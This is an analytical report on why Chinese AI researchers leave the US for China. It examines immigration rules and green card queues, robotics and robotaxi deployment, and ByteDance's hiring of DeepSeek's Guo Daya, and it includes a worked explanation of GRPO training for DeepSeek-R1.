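The most useful evidence would be the final offers to researchers who had one from each country. Comparing average pay can mislead because the researchers Tencent recruits from OpenAI may be much better or much worse than the average researcher at either company. The data would need to list cash and stock separately for each offer and include the vesting schedule, which sets when the employee owns the shares.

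Payroll records would help too, if they listed researchers separately. Tencent publishes its total staff costs, but most of its employees don't build AI models. A survey could provide some of the missing data by asking returnees what they earned in their last year abroad and first year in China, how much of it was cash, and whether they received a tax refund or subsidy. It should also include researchers who turned down a Chinese offer, since those who accepted probably had better offers.

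## How far does US immigration policy push Chinese researchers out?

US immigration policy probably drives out few established AI researchers. It puts more pressure on recent graduates, whose permission to stay may depend on an employer for most of a decade. Its largest effect may be on students who decide not to come. Even the best-known recent measure, a $100,000 fee on new work visas, didn't apply to most researchers already in the United States.

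The Financial Times feature cites the difficulty of getting from a student visa to a green card. A doctoral student born in China needs several separate permissions to do this, and one of them has recently become easier for well-paid AI researchers to get.

### From a student visa to a work visa

Doctoral students from China usually enter on an F-1 visa. Since 1979, students on F visas have been able to stay for as long as they keep studying (American Institute of Physics, *duration of status primer*). This helps doctoral students, whose degrees often take more than four years.

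After graduating, international students can work in their field for 12 months under a scheme called Optional Practical Training (OPT). Graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics can add another 24 months, according to National Law Review's *DHS Proposes Significant New OPT Fees for F-1 Students* (2026). A new AI researcher therefore has up to three years to find a longer-term visa.

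For most people that visa is the H-1B, which lasts up to six years. The employer has to apply for it. There are 65,000 new H-1Bs a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Halts Trump Visa Restrictions*. Universities are exempt from this cap, but companies like OpenAI and Google are not. When employers apply for more visas than the cap allows, a lottery decides who gets one.

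The lottery used to be random. In December 2025, DHS (2025), the Department of Homeland Security, replaced it with one that favours higher-paid workers. Each candidate now gets between one and four entries depending on the wage level of the job, as National Law Review's *Weighted Odds* (2026) sets out. If each entry has a probability q of winning, someone with n entries has roughly this chance of a place:

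chance = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 25 percent, a worker at the lowest wage level has a 25 percent chance and a worker at the highest has a 68 percent chance.

Some law firms reported that 50 to 60 percent of their candidates won places in 2026, up from about one in three in earlier years, according to Business Standard's *H-1B visa lottery FY2027*. At one firm, more than three in four people with a master's degree and a top-level wage succeeded. The government hasn't published its own figures, and these firms' clients may do better than average. But the improvement is large, and it compounds, because three years of post-study work usually leave time for three lotteries:

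| Chance in each lottery | Chance of winning at least once in three |
|---|---|
| 33% (random lottery) | 70% |
| 55% (typical of some law firms in 2026) | 91% |
| 75% (master's degree, top wage level) | 98% |

The new lottery probably helps the researchers whom Chinese companies most want to recruit. Salaries for researchers in OpenAI's visa filings start at $245,000, so few of them should get only one entry. Start-ups that pay mostly in stock are at more of a disadvantage, since the number of entries depends on wages.

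Researchers with an outstanding record can avoid the lottery by getting an O-1 visa, which is for people of extraordinary ability and has no yearly cap.

### The queue for a green card

An employer usually sponsors the green card too. In most cases it must first show that it can't find a qualified American for the job. The date the employer starts this process becomes the researcher's priority date, or place in the queue.

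The length of the queue depends on where the researcher was born. No country can normally receive more than 7 percent of the places that the law sets aside each year for family and employment green cards. The September 2026 issue of the State Department's *Visa Bulletin* (2026) gives the calculation for the year that ended that month:

(226,000 family places + 186,317 employment places) × 7% ≈ 28,862

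Citizenship doesn't matter, so a researcher from Shanghai who has become Canadian still waits in the Chinese queue.

AI researchers mostly use three employment categories. EB-1 is for "priority workers", including people of extraordinary ability, EB-2 is for people with advanced degrees, and EB-3 is for other professionals and skilled workers. EB-1 gets 28.6 percent of the employment places, or about 53,300. China's 7 percent share of those is about 3,700, which must cover applicants from every profession and their spouses and children. China can receive more if other countries leave places unused.

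Each month the State Department publishes two cut-off dates for each category. It approves only people whose priority dates are earlier than the first. The second is usually later and can allow people already in the country to submit their final application while they wait, as Hunton's *December 2026 Visa Bulletin* (2026) explains. These are the dates for December 2026, from the law firm copy in Visaserve's *visa bulletin* (2026):

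| Category | Born in China: approval | Born in China: application | Most other countries: approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB-1 | August 1, 2023 | July 1, 2024 | No queue |
| EB-2 | October 1, 2021 | January 1, 2023 | April 1, 2025 |
| EB-3 | January 22, 2022 | April 1, 2024 | June 15, 2024 |

### One researcher's wait

A hypothetical researcher born in Wuhan starts an American doctorate in 2016 and joins an AI company in 2021. She wins the H-1B lottery in 2022, and her employer begins the green card process in the EB-2 category on March 15, 2023.

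By December 2026 she has lived in the United States for ten years and has been in the queue for three years and nine months. The EB-2 cut-off for China is still more than 17 months earlier than her priority date. Her date is also two and a half months too late for her to submit a final application. A colleague born in France with the same priority date could already have a green card.

Her remaining wait is hard to predict. The Chinese EB-2 cut-off moved forward by only one month between the September and December bulletins. At that pace she would get her green card in spring 2031, eight years after her employer started the process. If the cut-off moved forward a month every month, she would get it in spring 2028. The cut-off may also stop or move backwards, since the State Department has warned that some dates could do so in the coming months, according to World Journal's *2026年12月綠卡排期幾停滯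 國務院：未來數月恐倒退* (2026).

Her employer could file a second petition in EB-3. Although EB-3 is a lower preference category, its application cut-off is April 2024, so she could submit her final application now. Applicants may get a work permit and permission to travel while they wait, according to National Law Review's *November 2026 Visa Bulletin* (2026). She would then depend much less on her employer.

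The extraordinary-ability route in EB-1 is better still. She can petition for herself, without an employer, and once the government has approved her EB-2 petition she can generally carry her March 2023 priority date over to EB-1. If officials accept that she is among the leading people in her field, that date puts her ahead of the EB-1 cut-off and she can get her green card without more queueing, which would save her roughly one and a half to four and a half years. But a Chinese researcher who first petitions in December 2026 would still have to wait, because she would join the queue 40 months behind the cut-off.

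The wait for a green card doesn't normally force a researcher on an H-1B to leave. Once the government has approved her employer's green card petition, she can keep extending her H-1B beyond six years until a green card is available. Immigration rules probably do most to push people out after a layoff, because an H-1B worker who loses her job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave.

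### Which rules have changed?

Several of the measures that attracted attention in 2025 and 2026 are not in force.

| Measure | People affected | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proclamation of May 2020 | Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" | No end date |
| Student-visa revocations, announced May 2025 | Chinese students, including those with Communist Party ties or in "critical fields" | Revocations had begun by the end of 2025 |
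| $100,000 H-1B fee, September 2025 | New H-1B workers hired from abroad | Suspended during court cases |
| Wage-weighted lottery, December 2025 | Workers who need a place under the H-1B cap | In force |
| Fixed stays for students, July 2026 | Students, especially on courses longer than four years | Struck down on November 16 |
| $103,265 H-1B fee, August 2026 | Workers who need a place under the H-1B cap | Proposed |
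| Post-study work fees, October 2026 | Students who use OPT, through their schools | Proposed |

President Trump imposed the $100,000 fee by proclamation on September 19, 2025, but very few employers ever paid it. Employers had previously paid about $2,000 to $5,000 for a new H-1B, according to IBTimes UK. In October the immigration agency explained that the fee covered only new petitions for people outside the United States, as AIP's *Visa and immigration policy* reports. Renewals were exempt, and so were people who changed from a student visa to an H-1B without leaving the country. OpenAI could therefore hire a Chinese graduate of Stanford without paying the fee, but would have had to pay it for a new H-1B worker hired directly from Beijing.

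The $100,000 fee may even have helped Chinese graduates who were already in America. Business Standard reports that immigration firms told Bloomberg Law the 2026 lottery was easier to win largely because the fee had shrunk the pool of applicants. The fee could also have discouraged people from leaving. A researcher who tried a job in Beijing and then wanted to come back might have needed a new petition from abroad, and some American employers would have refused to pay the fee.

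Federal courts disagreed about whether the fee was legal. A judge in Washington upheld it in December 2025 because the president has broad power to restrict entry. In June 2026 a judge in Massachusetts struck it down as a tax that the president had no authority to impose. The appeals court in Boston declined to revive the fee in July, according to National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government’s Appeal Proceeds* (2026).

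Trump nevertheless extended the $100,000 H-1B fee for another year in September. Soon afterwards, a judge in California ruled that the agencies had not followed the required procedures. AIP calls the ruling a preliminary injunction, while Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies* reports that the judge vacated the policies behind the fee.

The proposed $103,265 fee would matter more to Chinese graduates because it would cover every petition under the cap, apparently including those for people already in the country. The law limits immigration fees to the cost of providing the service, but Homeland Security argues that a six-figure fee is legal because the money would also support other agencies that handle immigration. AIP expects lawsuits over this interpretation.

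The post-study work proposal would charge schools $70,000 when a student first uses OPT and $30,000 for a later extension. Schools could pass the cost on to students or employers. If both proposals took effect, keeping a new graduate in the country through OPT and then an H-1B could cost just over $203,000 in fees. A leading AI company could probably afford this for someone it badly wanted, but a start-up or a less profitable employer might hire an American instead.

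Under the fixed-stay rule, students would have needed the government's approval to stay longer than four years, so anyone doing a five-year doctorate would have needed it to finish. A court blocked the rule in September 2026, the day before it was due to start, and vacated it two months later, according to Envoy Global's *U.S. Federal Court Vacates Fixed Terms of Admission* (2026).

Court victories don't remove all the uncertainty. In 2025 the administration suddenly ended the legal status of thousands of international students and detained and deported many of them, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration proposes $70,000 fee for int'l students to work in US* (2026). A student choosing between Berkeley and Tsinghua has to guess what the rules will be in five years, so they might reasonably worry even about a rule that a judge has just blocked.

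### The China Initiative and the surveys

Researchers' fear of the US government predates these measures. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft. Prosecutors also charged academics over undisclosed links to China. They charged Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later.

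Many of the high-profile cases collapsed in this way, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. They cite a 2021 survey in which 42 percent of university researchers who identify as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Several engineers and researchers also told Sheehan and Zhuang that American customs officers had taken and searched their electronic devices or those of friends and colleagues.

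The survey is good evidence that many Chinese scientists felt under suspicion, but it doesn't show how many left as a result. People can resent their treatment and still stay for their job or their children's school. The survey also covers only universities. Academics are more exposed than researchers at Google DeepMind because they often have to disclose foreign ties when they apply for federal grants, and the China Initiative led to criminal cases over some of those disclosures.

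Studies of actual departures are more useful. Sheehan and Zhuang write that several found the number of Chinese-origin researchers returning to China rose sharply across many disciplines. The timing fits the Justice Department's prosecutions, but China was also spending more on science and the pandemic had cut many people off from their families, so the prosecutions can't account for the whole increase.

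Sheehan and Zhuang's own group of 100 AI researchers is a better test for AI because all were at American institutions in 2019, early in the China Initiative and before the pandemic. In late 2025, 87 were at American institutions. That is close to the historical stay rate, so American hostility and Chinese opportunities together may have caused no additional departures, and probably caused no more than about 11 per 100 researchers.

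Universities might have lost more people than companies. Five of the ten who moved to China became professors there, as one would expect if the prosecutions mainly affected academics. But five people are too few to establish a pattern, and some may have left for a better laboratory or to be near their parents.

### What Chinese students say

Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, which covers the 2025 NeurIPS conference, describes students who worry about the government but also talk about jobs. A doctoral student at the University of Texas thought people with O-1 visas should be safe but wasn't sure what Trump would do. Another, at the University of Florida, was working on sensors with military uses and found the atmosphere towards China tense, but was still considering permanent residence and a job with an American defence company.

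Nikkei Asia reported that distrust of the US government was making students uncertain about American employers, but a Princeton student who was thinking of joining ByteDance explained that China now offers work at the frontier of AI as well. Ten years ago, a student who was nervous about visas might have put up with the uncertainty because the best jobs were in California. Now that China has such jobs too, the same worry can be enough to change the decision, even if the rules are no stricter.

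The Texas student estimated that 70 percent of the AI researchers around them stay in the United States and 30 percent return to China. The 30 percent figure is one person's impression, but it is close to The Economist's 28 percent and well above the 10 percent in Sheehan and Zhuang's group, whose members were already in America in 2019.

Immigration rules could explain part of that difference. A new graduate still faces the lottery and the green card queue, while many people who have worked in America for fifteen years have finished with both. But younger people might be more mobile under any visa system, because they are less likely to own a house or have children in school, and China has had excellent AI laboratories for most of their careers.

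### Leaving Anthropic but staying in America

Researchers who leave a company because of hostility at work may still stay in the country. The physicist Yao Shunyu (姚顺宇), who shares a romanised name with Tencent's chief AI scientist, gave Anthropic's statements about China as one of his reasons for leaving the company in September 2025. He then joined Google DeepMind and stayed in the United States.

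His case supports the Financial Times' claim that some Chinese researchers in Silicon Valley no longer feel welcome. But it also shows how easily a sought-after researcher can respond by changing employers. If another American laboratory offers similar work without the offending statements, he does not need to move to Beijing to avoid them. The pressure to leave the country would be greater if every leading American laboratory took Anthropic's position, or if the government made Chinese researchers unwelcome at all of them.

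Tencent's Yao Shunyu (姚顺雨) left the US, but his public explanation was about Tencent's products and problems, and it does not support the idea that visas drove him out.

### Do the dates fit?

Recent immigration policy does little to explain when the four researchers in the Financial Times feature moved. Roger Jiang left OpenAI in 2023, when Joe Biden was president. Wu Yonghui joined ByteDance in February 2025, a month after Trump returned to office and before the main measures against students. Yao's move to Tencent became public in mid-September 2025, days before Trump announced the $100,000 fee, and only Zhou Hao moved after that announcement.

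None of the four has said publicly that he left because of a visa problem, and there is no public information on whether any of them ever waited for a green card. Wu's 17 years at Google would have been long enough for most people to get through the queue, but that doesn't establish his own status.

The jump the headhunters reported fits the timing somewhat better. It covers the twelve months from April 2025, a period that included the student-visa revocations and the fee. But neither measure was aimed at experienced staff at American labs, and Chinese companies were also raising their offers after DeepSeek's success. It is plausible that the measures worked indirectly, by making people who were personally safe feel that the country was turning against them, but that effect is almost impossible to measure with a count of placements.

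Conference data can't yet show how far the new immigration rules push Chinese researchers out. Authors submitted papers for NeurIPS 2025 in May of that year, before the H-1B fee and the new lottery existed. Any effect of the 2025 and 2026 rules on where researchers live will show up more clearly in papers from 2027 onwards.

Comparing people on either side of the green card cut-off could separate the effect of visa trouble from other reasons for leaving. Someone whose priority date is July 20, 2023 can get a green card through EB-1 in December 2026, while someone with a date two weeks later has to wait. The two are probably similar in age, ability and pay. If visa trouble is a major cause of departures, people just behind the cut-off should leave more often than people just ahead of it, especially after the dates have hardly moved for a long time. This comparison would require the government's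 records.

Comparing Chinese researchers with Indian ones gives a cruder test. The EB-2 cut-off for India is November 2013, so Indians now at the front of that queue have waited 13 years, compared with about five for Chinese applicants. If long waits were enough to send people home, Indians should be leaving much faster. But India has far fewer companies that train large models, so Indian researchers have less reason to go back. A low return rate among them would mainly suggest that long waits do little unless there is an attractive job at home.

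### Students who never come

Policy probably has more influence on people who haven't yet moved to the US, because staying in China is easier than leaving an American job and home. In 2025–26, new international enrolment at American universities fell by 17 percent and graduate enrolment by 12 percent, according to federal data in AAU's *Policy actions against international students* (2026). AIP links much of the recent decline to uncertainty about immigration rules, including the H-1B fee, checks on applicants' social media and the detention of people already in the country.

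The Association of American Universities (AAU) sued to stop the H-1B fee, so it has an interest in emphasising the damage. The enrolment figures come from the government, but they cover students from every country and in every subject, so Chinese AI students may have stayed away at a higher or lower rate.

Even a modest fall in the number of Chinese students matters. Suppose 100 would have started AI doctorates in the United States this year, but 12 of them stay at home instead. If 87 percent of those 12 would eventually have settled in the United States, the country loses about 10 long-term researchers from this year's intake, as many as moved to China in six years from Sheehan and Zhuang's group of 100. If the fall lasts, it loses another 10 from next year's intake.

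US policy doesn't explain every student's decision to stay in China. The careers official estimated that far fewer Tsinghua engineers apply for American doctorates now than before the pandemic, so some of the fall may predate the 2025 measures. Chinese universities and companies also improved over that period. The China Initiative and the 2020 proclamation could have contributed to the fall, but a student who chooses Tsinghua over Stanford because the research is just as good would do so even with a guaranteed visa.

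## Does faster use of AI in industry draw researchers to China?

Faster use of AI in industry gives some robotics researchers a good reason to move to China, but it explains much less about why language-model researchers move. Chinese companies make nearly all the world's humanoid robots, and Chinese factories install more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined. China and the United States are roughly level in robotaxis.

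The argument in the Financial Times feature makes two claims. The first is that Chinese companies put new algorithms into factories, vehicles and consumer products sooner than American companies do, so a researcher's work has an effect sooner. The second is that researchers care enough about this to change countries. Deployment figures can test only the first claim, and only roughly, because they count machines rather than measure how long an idea takes to get from a laboratory into a machine.

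### How the two countries compare

China's lead is largest in humanoid robots. Unitree, a company in Hangzhou, shipped more than 5,500 in 2025, while Tesla, Figure AI and Agility Robotics shipped roughly 150 each, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's Unitree ships more than 5,500 humanoid robots in 2025* (2026). Fortune (2026) cites a Barclays estimate that Chinese robots made up about 85 percent of the world market that year. In the first half of 2026, Chinese manufacturers shipped more than 97 percent of about 19,100 robots, TechNode (2026) reports.

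Some of these robots go to researchers and educators, among whom Unitree's main model sells especially well, according to Counterpoint Research. But industrial and commercial uses accounted for more than 70 percent of shipments in early 2026, up from about 50 percent a year earlier, and some Chinese humanoids now work on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. A researcher who improves a robot's grip can test the improvement in many more places in China.

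The evidence on ordinary factory robots is more mixed. Chinese factories installed 354,000 in 2025, or 59 percent of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026). American factories installed nearly 38,500, according to Xinhua's report on the same study. But the United States has 307 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers and China has 166, according to Computer & Automation. China installs more robots because it has far more manufacturing, and the typical American factory is probably more automated.

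For a researcher who wants to see a new method in use, the total number of robots installed probably matters more than their density, because each new installation is a chance to try the method. But many industrial robots only repeat movements that an engineer programmed, so they need little AI research. Foreign suppliers also provided about 45 percent of the robots that China installed, or roughly 159,000 machines, which is four times the American market. An engineer at a Japanese or German robot maker can therefore reach Chinese factories without moving there.

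China and the United States are much closer in robotaxis. DIGITIMES's *美中Robotaxi市場邁入爆發成長 2026年產值成長100% 合計估達8.5億美元* (2026) counts more than 6,700 robotaxis in six Chinese cities and nearly 6,000 in 14 American ones. It values the American market at about $700 million for 2026 and the Chinese market at about $150 million. Lower fares in China probably explain some of that gap.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has around 4,000 cars, according to InsideEVs' *Uber Wants Thousands Of Robotaxis By 2027. Waymo Is Already There*. The cars complete more than 500,000 paid trips a week. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave 3.2 million driverless rides in the first quarter of 2026, Bamboo Works reports. That is an average of roughly 250,000 a week, though the service gave more than 350,000 in the busiest week and has probably grown since.

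The companies' vehicles have also driven similar distances. Apollo Go's had covered more than 390 million kilometres (about 242 million miles) autonomously by the end of October, according to Baidu (2026). *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) reports that Waymo's had passed 200 million miles by August. An engineer can therefore see driving software on real streets without leaving California.

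The feature attributes the slower American pace partly to regulation, but regulators slow Chinese companies too. China stopped issuing new licences for fully driverless vehicles in April 2026, after dozens of Apollo Go cars suddenly stopped in Wuhan and stranded passengers, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review* reports that China later resumed issuing them in some cities after a safety review. US rules vary by state, and most of Tesla's robotaxis operate in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions.

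Comparing how much ordinary businesses use AI is harder. A fair comparison would require surveying companies in both countries with the same questions, and company accounts are a poor substitute. Baidu's revenue from outside customers' use of AI models on its cloud platform grew more than twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but its revenue from AI applications was flat. Chinese businesses are buying more AI, but these figures don't establish whether they are adopting it faster than American businesses.

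Government policy explains some of China's lead. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 directs AI research towards physical uses, with robots at the centre, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). The plan makes demand for robotics researchers more dependable for now, but that demand could fall if the government's priorities change.

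### Why robot makers want to be in Shenzhen

Steve Hsu's argument about Shenzhen concerns how quickly a team can learn from its mistakes. Suppose a team is working on a humanoid robot's knee, which contains a motor, a gearbox, sensors and a small circuit board. The team first trains the walking software in a simulation, where falls do no damage, and then tries it on a real robot. Real joints bend, heat up and wear in ways the simulation doesn't capture well, so the robot falls and breaks a gear.

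The engineers take the knee apart to find out whether the software or the gear was at fault. If they decide on a thicker gear, they may also need a larger housing, which makes the leg heavier and changes how the robot balances. They order the parts, put the leg back together, adjust the software and test the leg again. The next weakness often appears only after they fix the first, so they can't solve every problem in a single redesign.

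In Shenzhen, an engineer can take the broken gear to the supplier, talk to the people who made it and soon collect a new version. A team in California may use the same supplier but has to explain the problem from a distance and wait for the delivery. Over a year, the waiting adds up:

design cycles per year = working days ÷ (days of work per cycle + days waiting for parts)

Suppose a team has 250 working days and needs 10 of them to redesign, assemble and test each version. Local parts arrive in 2 days and shipped parts in 10. These numbers are invented, but they show when distance matters:

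| Type of project | Work per cycle | Wait for parts | Cycles in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly mechanical, local parts | 10 days | 2 days | 20.8 |
| Mostly mechanical, shipped parts | 10 days | 10 days | 12.5 |
| Mostly software, local parts | 40 days | 2 days | 6.0 |
| Mostly software, shipped parts | 40 days | 10 days | 5.0 |

The mechanical team completes about two-thirds more cycles with local parts. If each cycle removes 5 percent of the remaining faults, 20 cycles leave 36 of every 100 original faults, and 12 cycles leave 54. For the team that spends most of its time on software, local parts add only one cycle a year.

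Repair time also affects how much training data a team can collect. If a robot runs for 10 days before it fails, it works 83 percent of the time when replacing the part takes 2 days, and half the time when it takes 10. With the longer repair time, a team with 12 robots would have 6 running on a typical day instead of 10, and would collect correspondingly less data.

An American team can reduce both disadvantages. It can stock spare gears, work on the arm while it waits for knee parts, or test more in simulation. But spares don't help with a part the team has just redesigned, so Shenzhen's advantage is greatest for a young company whose robot is still changing. That describes Roger Jiang's start-up better than an established manufacturer.

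American companies can also buy Chinese hardware. The carmaker Geely builds Waymo's newest vehicle, the Ojai, in China, and Waymo adds its driving system in Arizona. Lautier reports in *Robotaxis : Waymo grossit à toute allure, mais l'Europe doit encore patienter* that the vehicle costs about $75,000 less to produce than the Jaguar it replaces, but a 102.5 percent American tariff offsets much of the saving. Waymo's researchers benefit from Chinese manufacturing while living in the United States. This arrangement works for a finished vehicle that Waymo orders in the thousands, but probably less well for a prototype that changes every two weeks.

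Even in China, much of the learning happens away from the hardware. Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) explains that the company, which had 2,768 robotaxis in September, uses reinforcement learning to train its driving software in simulated traffic. Researchers who specialise in this training need computers and good records of real journeys more than they need a nearby gear supplier.

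### Why the argument is weaker for language models

Language model researchers also work in cycles. They train a model, test it for weaknesses, change the data or the method and train it again. They wait mostly for chips rather than machined parts, which gives the United States an advantage. American engineers have a regular supply of Nvidia's most advanced chips, as The Economist notes, while US export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy.

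The calculation for robots therefore works against China when applied to training models. Suppose a team spends two days planning each experiment and ten days training the model. It can run about 21 experiments in 250 days. With half the computing power, training takes about 20 days, and the team can run only about 11. A researcher who leaves Google DeepMind for a Chinese company with fewer chips could therefore test ideas more slowly, even if the company quickly puts the successful ones into products.

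How much this deters people depends on the employer. It would be less of a worry at ByteDance, which has a large chip budget, than at a small start-up.

OpenAI and Google can also put a new model into products that very large numbers of people already use, so joining Tencent or Alibaba gives a researcher little advantage in reaching users. Deployment is a stronger attraction for researchers who work on agents, as Yao Shunyu's reasons for choosing Tencent suggest, but it would be less relevant to someone who works on pre-training.

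### Leading a team and choosing projects

Some returnees talk less about industry than about their own careers. Those who spoke to Mint felt it was harder for a Chinese person to reach a leadership role in the United States, and some moved for more professional freedom. Jeff Li, who worked at Microsoft near Seattle, wanted to try product management but thought American companies tended to hire Chinese people as engineers. He moved to Beijing at the end of 2021 and now builds AI agents for a start-up. He said his friends in America have green cards and houses but less flexibility in their careers.

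After his master's degree at New York University, Li could stay in the United States on his visa only if he worked in computer science.

Zhang Kai left a professorship at Yale in 2026 for the University of Science and Technology of China. He told Mint that it was becoming harder for Chinese researchers to lead ambitious projects in the United States and that "invisible restrictions exist". Zhang studies the inside of cells and worked in a university system where the US government has investigated researchers' links to China, so his experience may not be much like that of an engineer at OpenAI. Another returnee, an AI scholar whom Mint doesn't name, felt he had faced racial discrimination while being ineligible for programmes that help underrepresented minorities.

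These accounts are believable, but there are very few of them. Of the three people who have explained a professional motive under their own names, only Yao had worked on AI at a leading American laboratory. The careers of the researchers in the Financial Times feature also give mixed evidence. Yao became chief AI scientist of one of China's largest companies at 27, which would have been very unlikely at OpenAI. But Wu Yonghui had already reached a senior position at Google, as a vice president.

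Chinese companies may offer people like Yao and Wu senior posts simply because they are short of experienced researchers. In that case, a researcher could be promoted faster in China even if American employers treated everyone fairly. To show that Chinese staff face a barrier in the United States, someone would have to compare their promotions with those of colleagues with the same experience who did equally good work.

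### Long hours and competition

The best-known drawback of working in China is "996", a schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week, or 72 hours including meals. Li named it as one of the downsides of going home. It also makes the pay less attractive. At those hours, the mid-level researcher whose real salary is higher in Beijing would still earn less per hour than in San Francisco if the American job took under about 48 hours a week.

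Early-career researchers who had recently returned, or had moved back and forth, gave The Economist similar accounts. Some complained of long hours and fierce competition at fast-growing Chinese companies, and some still thought America had the stronger research environment. But they said that, on balance, a strong job market, interesting work and being near their families mattered more.

These people's views are useful evidence because they knew both countries and were willing to criticise China. But most had already decided to return to China, so they unsurprisingly thought the advantages outweighed the drawbacks. Researchers who turned down a Chinese job because of the hours might weigh them very differently.

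### How to separate this motive from pay

If quick access to factories and parts draws people to China, robotics researchers should return at a higher rate than language model researchers. Nobody has published that comparison. It would require tracking researchers in both fields, as Sheehan and Zhuang did for AI researchers in general.

Their group of 100 would be much too small to split in two. If 10 percent of language model researchers and 15 percent of robotics researchers moved to China over six years, a study would need about 700 people in each field to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

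Differences in pay could still distort the result. Language model researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic may give up a lot of stock if they leave, while robotics researchers at universities give up much less. Robotics researchers might therefore return more often even if they didn't care about Shenzhen. The study would have to compare people whose Chinese offers were equally good relative to their American pay.

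Comparing researchers within robotics would also help show whether factories draw them to China. If they do, people who design joints and hands should be more eager to move than people who train robots in simulation, and they should prefer Shenzhen to a city with fewer suppliers. If both groups returned equally often and went wherever the salary was highest, the factories probably had little influence on their decisions.

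## Why did ByteDance hire Guo Daya from DeepSeek, and on what terms?

ByteDance hired Guo Daya in the spring of 2026 to strengthen its work on agents and coding, where it trailed the leading American companies and had started later than some Chinese start-ups. The Chinese business outlet LatePost reported that he could earn an average of about 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year. ByteDance denied the report, but the two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the reported figure depends on the future value of company stock.

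Guo's public profiles show that he has studied and worked only in China. His case therefore gives some idea of how much Chinese companies value researchers they don't need to recruit back from the US.

### An education in China

Guo comes from Zhuhai, in Guangdong province, and entered Sun Yat-sen University in 2014, according to 字母榜's *Why must the big tech companies compete to recruit Guo Daya?* In his final undergraduate year he won a place on the university's joint doctoral programme with Microsoft Research Asia. He had already published papers at two leading conferences as an intern there, so he met the university's publication requirement for a doctorate on his third day in the programme. He finished in 2023 and joined DeepSeek.

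Much of his research is about code. In 2020 he and Feng Zhangyin were joint first authors of CodeBERT, a model trained on both programs and ordinary language. It can find code that matches a written description, or describe what a piece of code does. In part of its training, another model replaces some words in a program with plausible wrong ones, and CodeBERT has to spot them. This works even for code without written descriptions, so the team could use far more training data.

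Tech Buzz China's *GUO Daya (郭达雅)* (2026) labels Guo a returnee, apparently by mistake, since the profile lists no study or job abroad. He did get some of his training from an American company, Microsoft, but at its laboratory in Beijing.

At DeepSeek, Guo was first author of the DeepSeek-Coder paper, which introduced a series of models for programming. DeepSeek built its next project, a model for mathematics, from one of these because the team found that a model trained on code learned mathematics better than a general one. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also introduced the training method that DeepSeek later used for R1.

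### How DeepSeek trained R1

The method is called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. In reinforcement learning, a score means little without a comparison, because a right answer is more impressive on a very hard question than on an easy one.

The usual method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second model to predict the score. That model is typically about as large as the first, so it uses a lot of memory and computing time. GRPO removes the second model. Instead, the first model answers the same question several times, and each answer's score is compared with the average.

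First the model writes a group of answers to one question. A program then scores each answer. In mathematics it checks the final result, and in programming it runs the code on a set of tests. The next step converts each score into an "advantage", which measures how much better or worse the answer is than the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

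Finally, training adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

Suppose the question is 17 × 24, and the model gives four answers, of which only 408 is right. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, √0.1875, or about 0.43.

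| Answer | Score | Score − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| 398 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 418 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 388 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The right answer's advantage is three times as large as each wrong answer's disadvantage. If three answers were right and one was wrong, each right answer would get +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. Training therefore gives more weight to an answer whose result is rare in its group, whether it is right or wrong.

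If all four answers were right, or all four wrong, every difference from the mean would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a later variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

GRPO also limits how far the model can change. An answer with a positive advantage earns no further credit once it has become 1 + ε times as likely as before, where ε is a number the team chooses. A separate penalty helps keep the model close to a reference copy of itself.

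DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company first used GRPO to train an experimental model, R1-Zero. The team started from a pre-trained model and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the team rewarded only correct results and putting the reasoning and answer in the required format. The team didn't grade the reasoning itself, but it was part of each answer, so habits that tended to lead to correct results became more common. The model began to write much longer answers, check its work and try alternatives.

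The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary school students. R1-Zero got 15.6 percent of the answers right at the start of training and 77.9 percent at the end, well above the average human competitor. When the team took the most common of several answers to each question, the score rose to 86.7 percent.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, the team added several thousand examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training, some on ordinary tasks such as writing. The AIME score barely changed, reaching 79.8 percent, so most of R1's mathematical ability was already present in R1-Zero. The score on AlpacaEval, a test of following general instructions, rose from 24.7 to 87.6.

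Later models have overtaken R1. By April 2025, less than three months after R1's release, ByteDance Seed had reported that Seed-Thinking-v1.5 scored 86.7 percent on the same AIME test. The gap is wider in programming, where R1 fixed 49.2 percent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 76.5 percent for ByteDance's Seed2.0 Pro a year later.

### What Guo contributed

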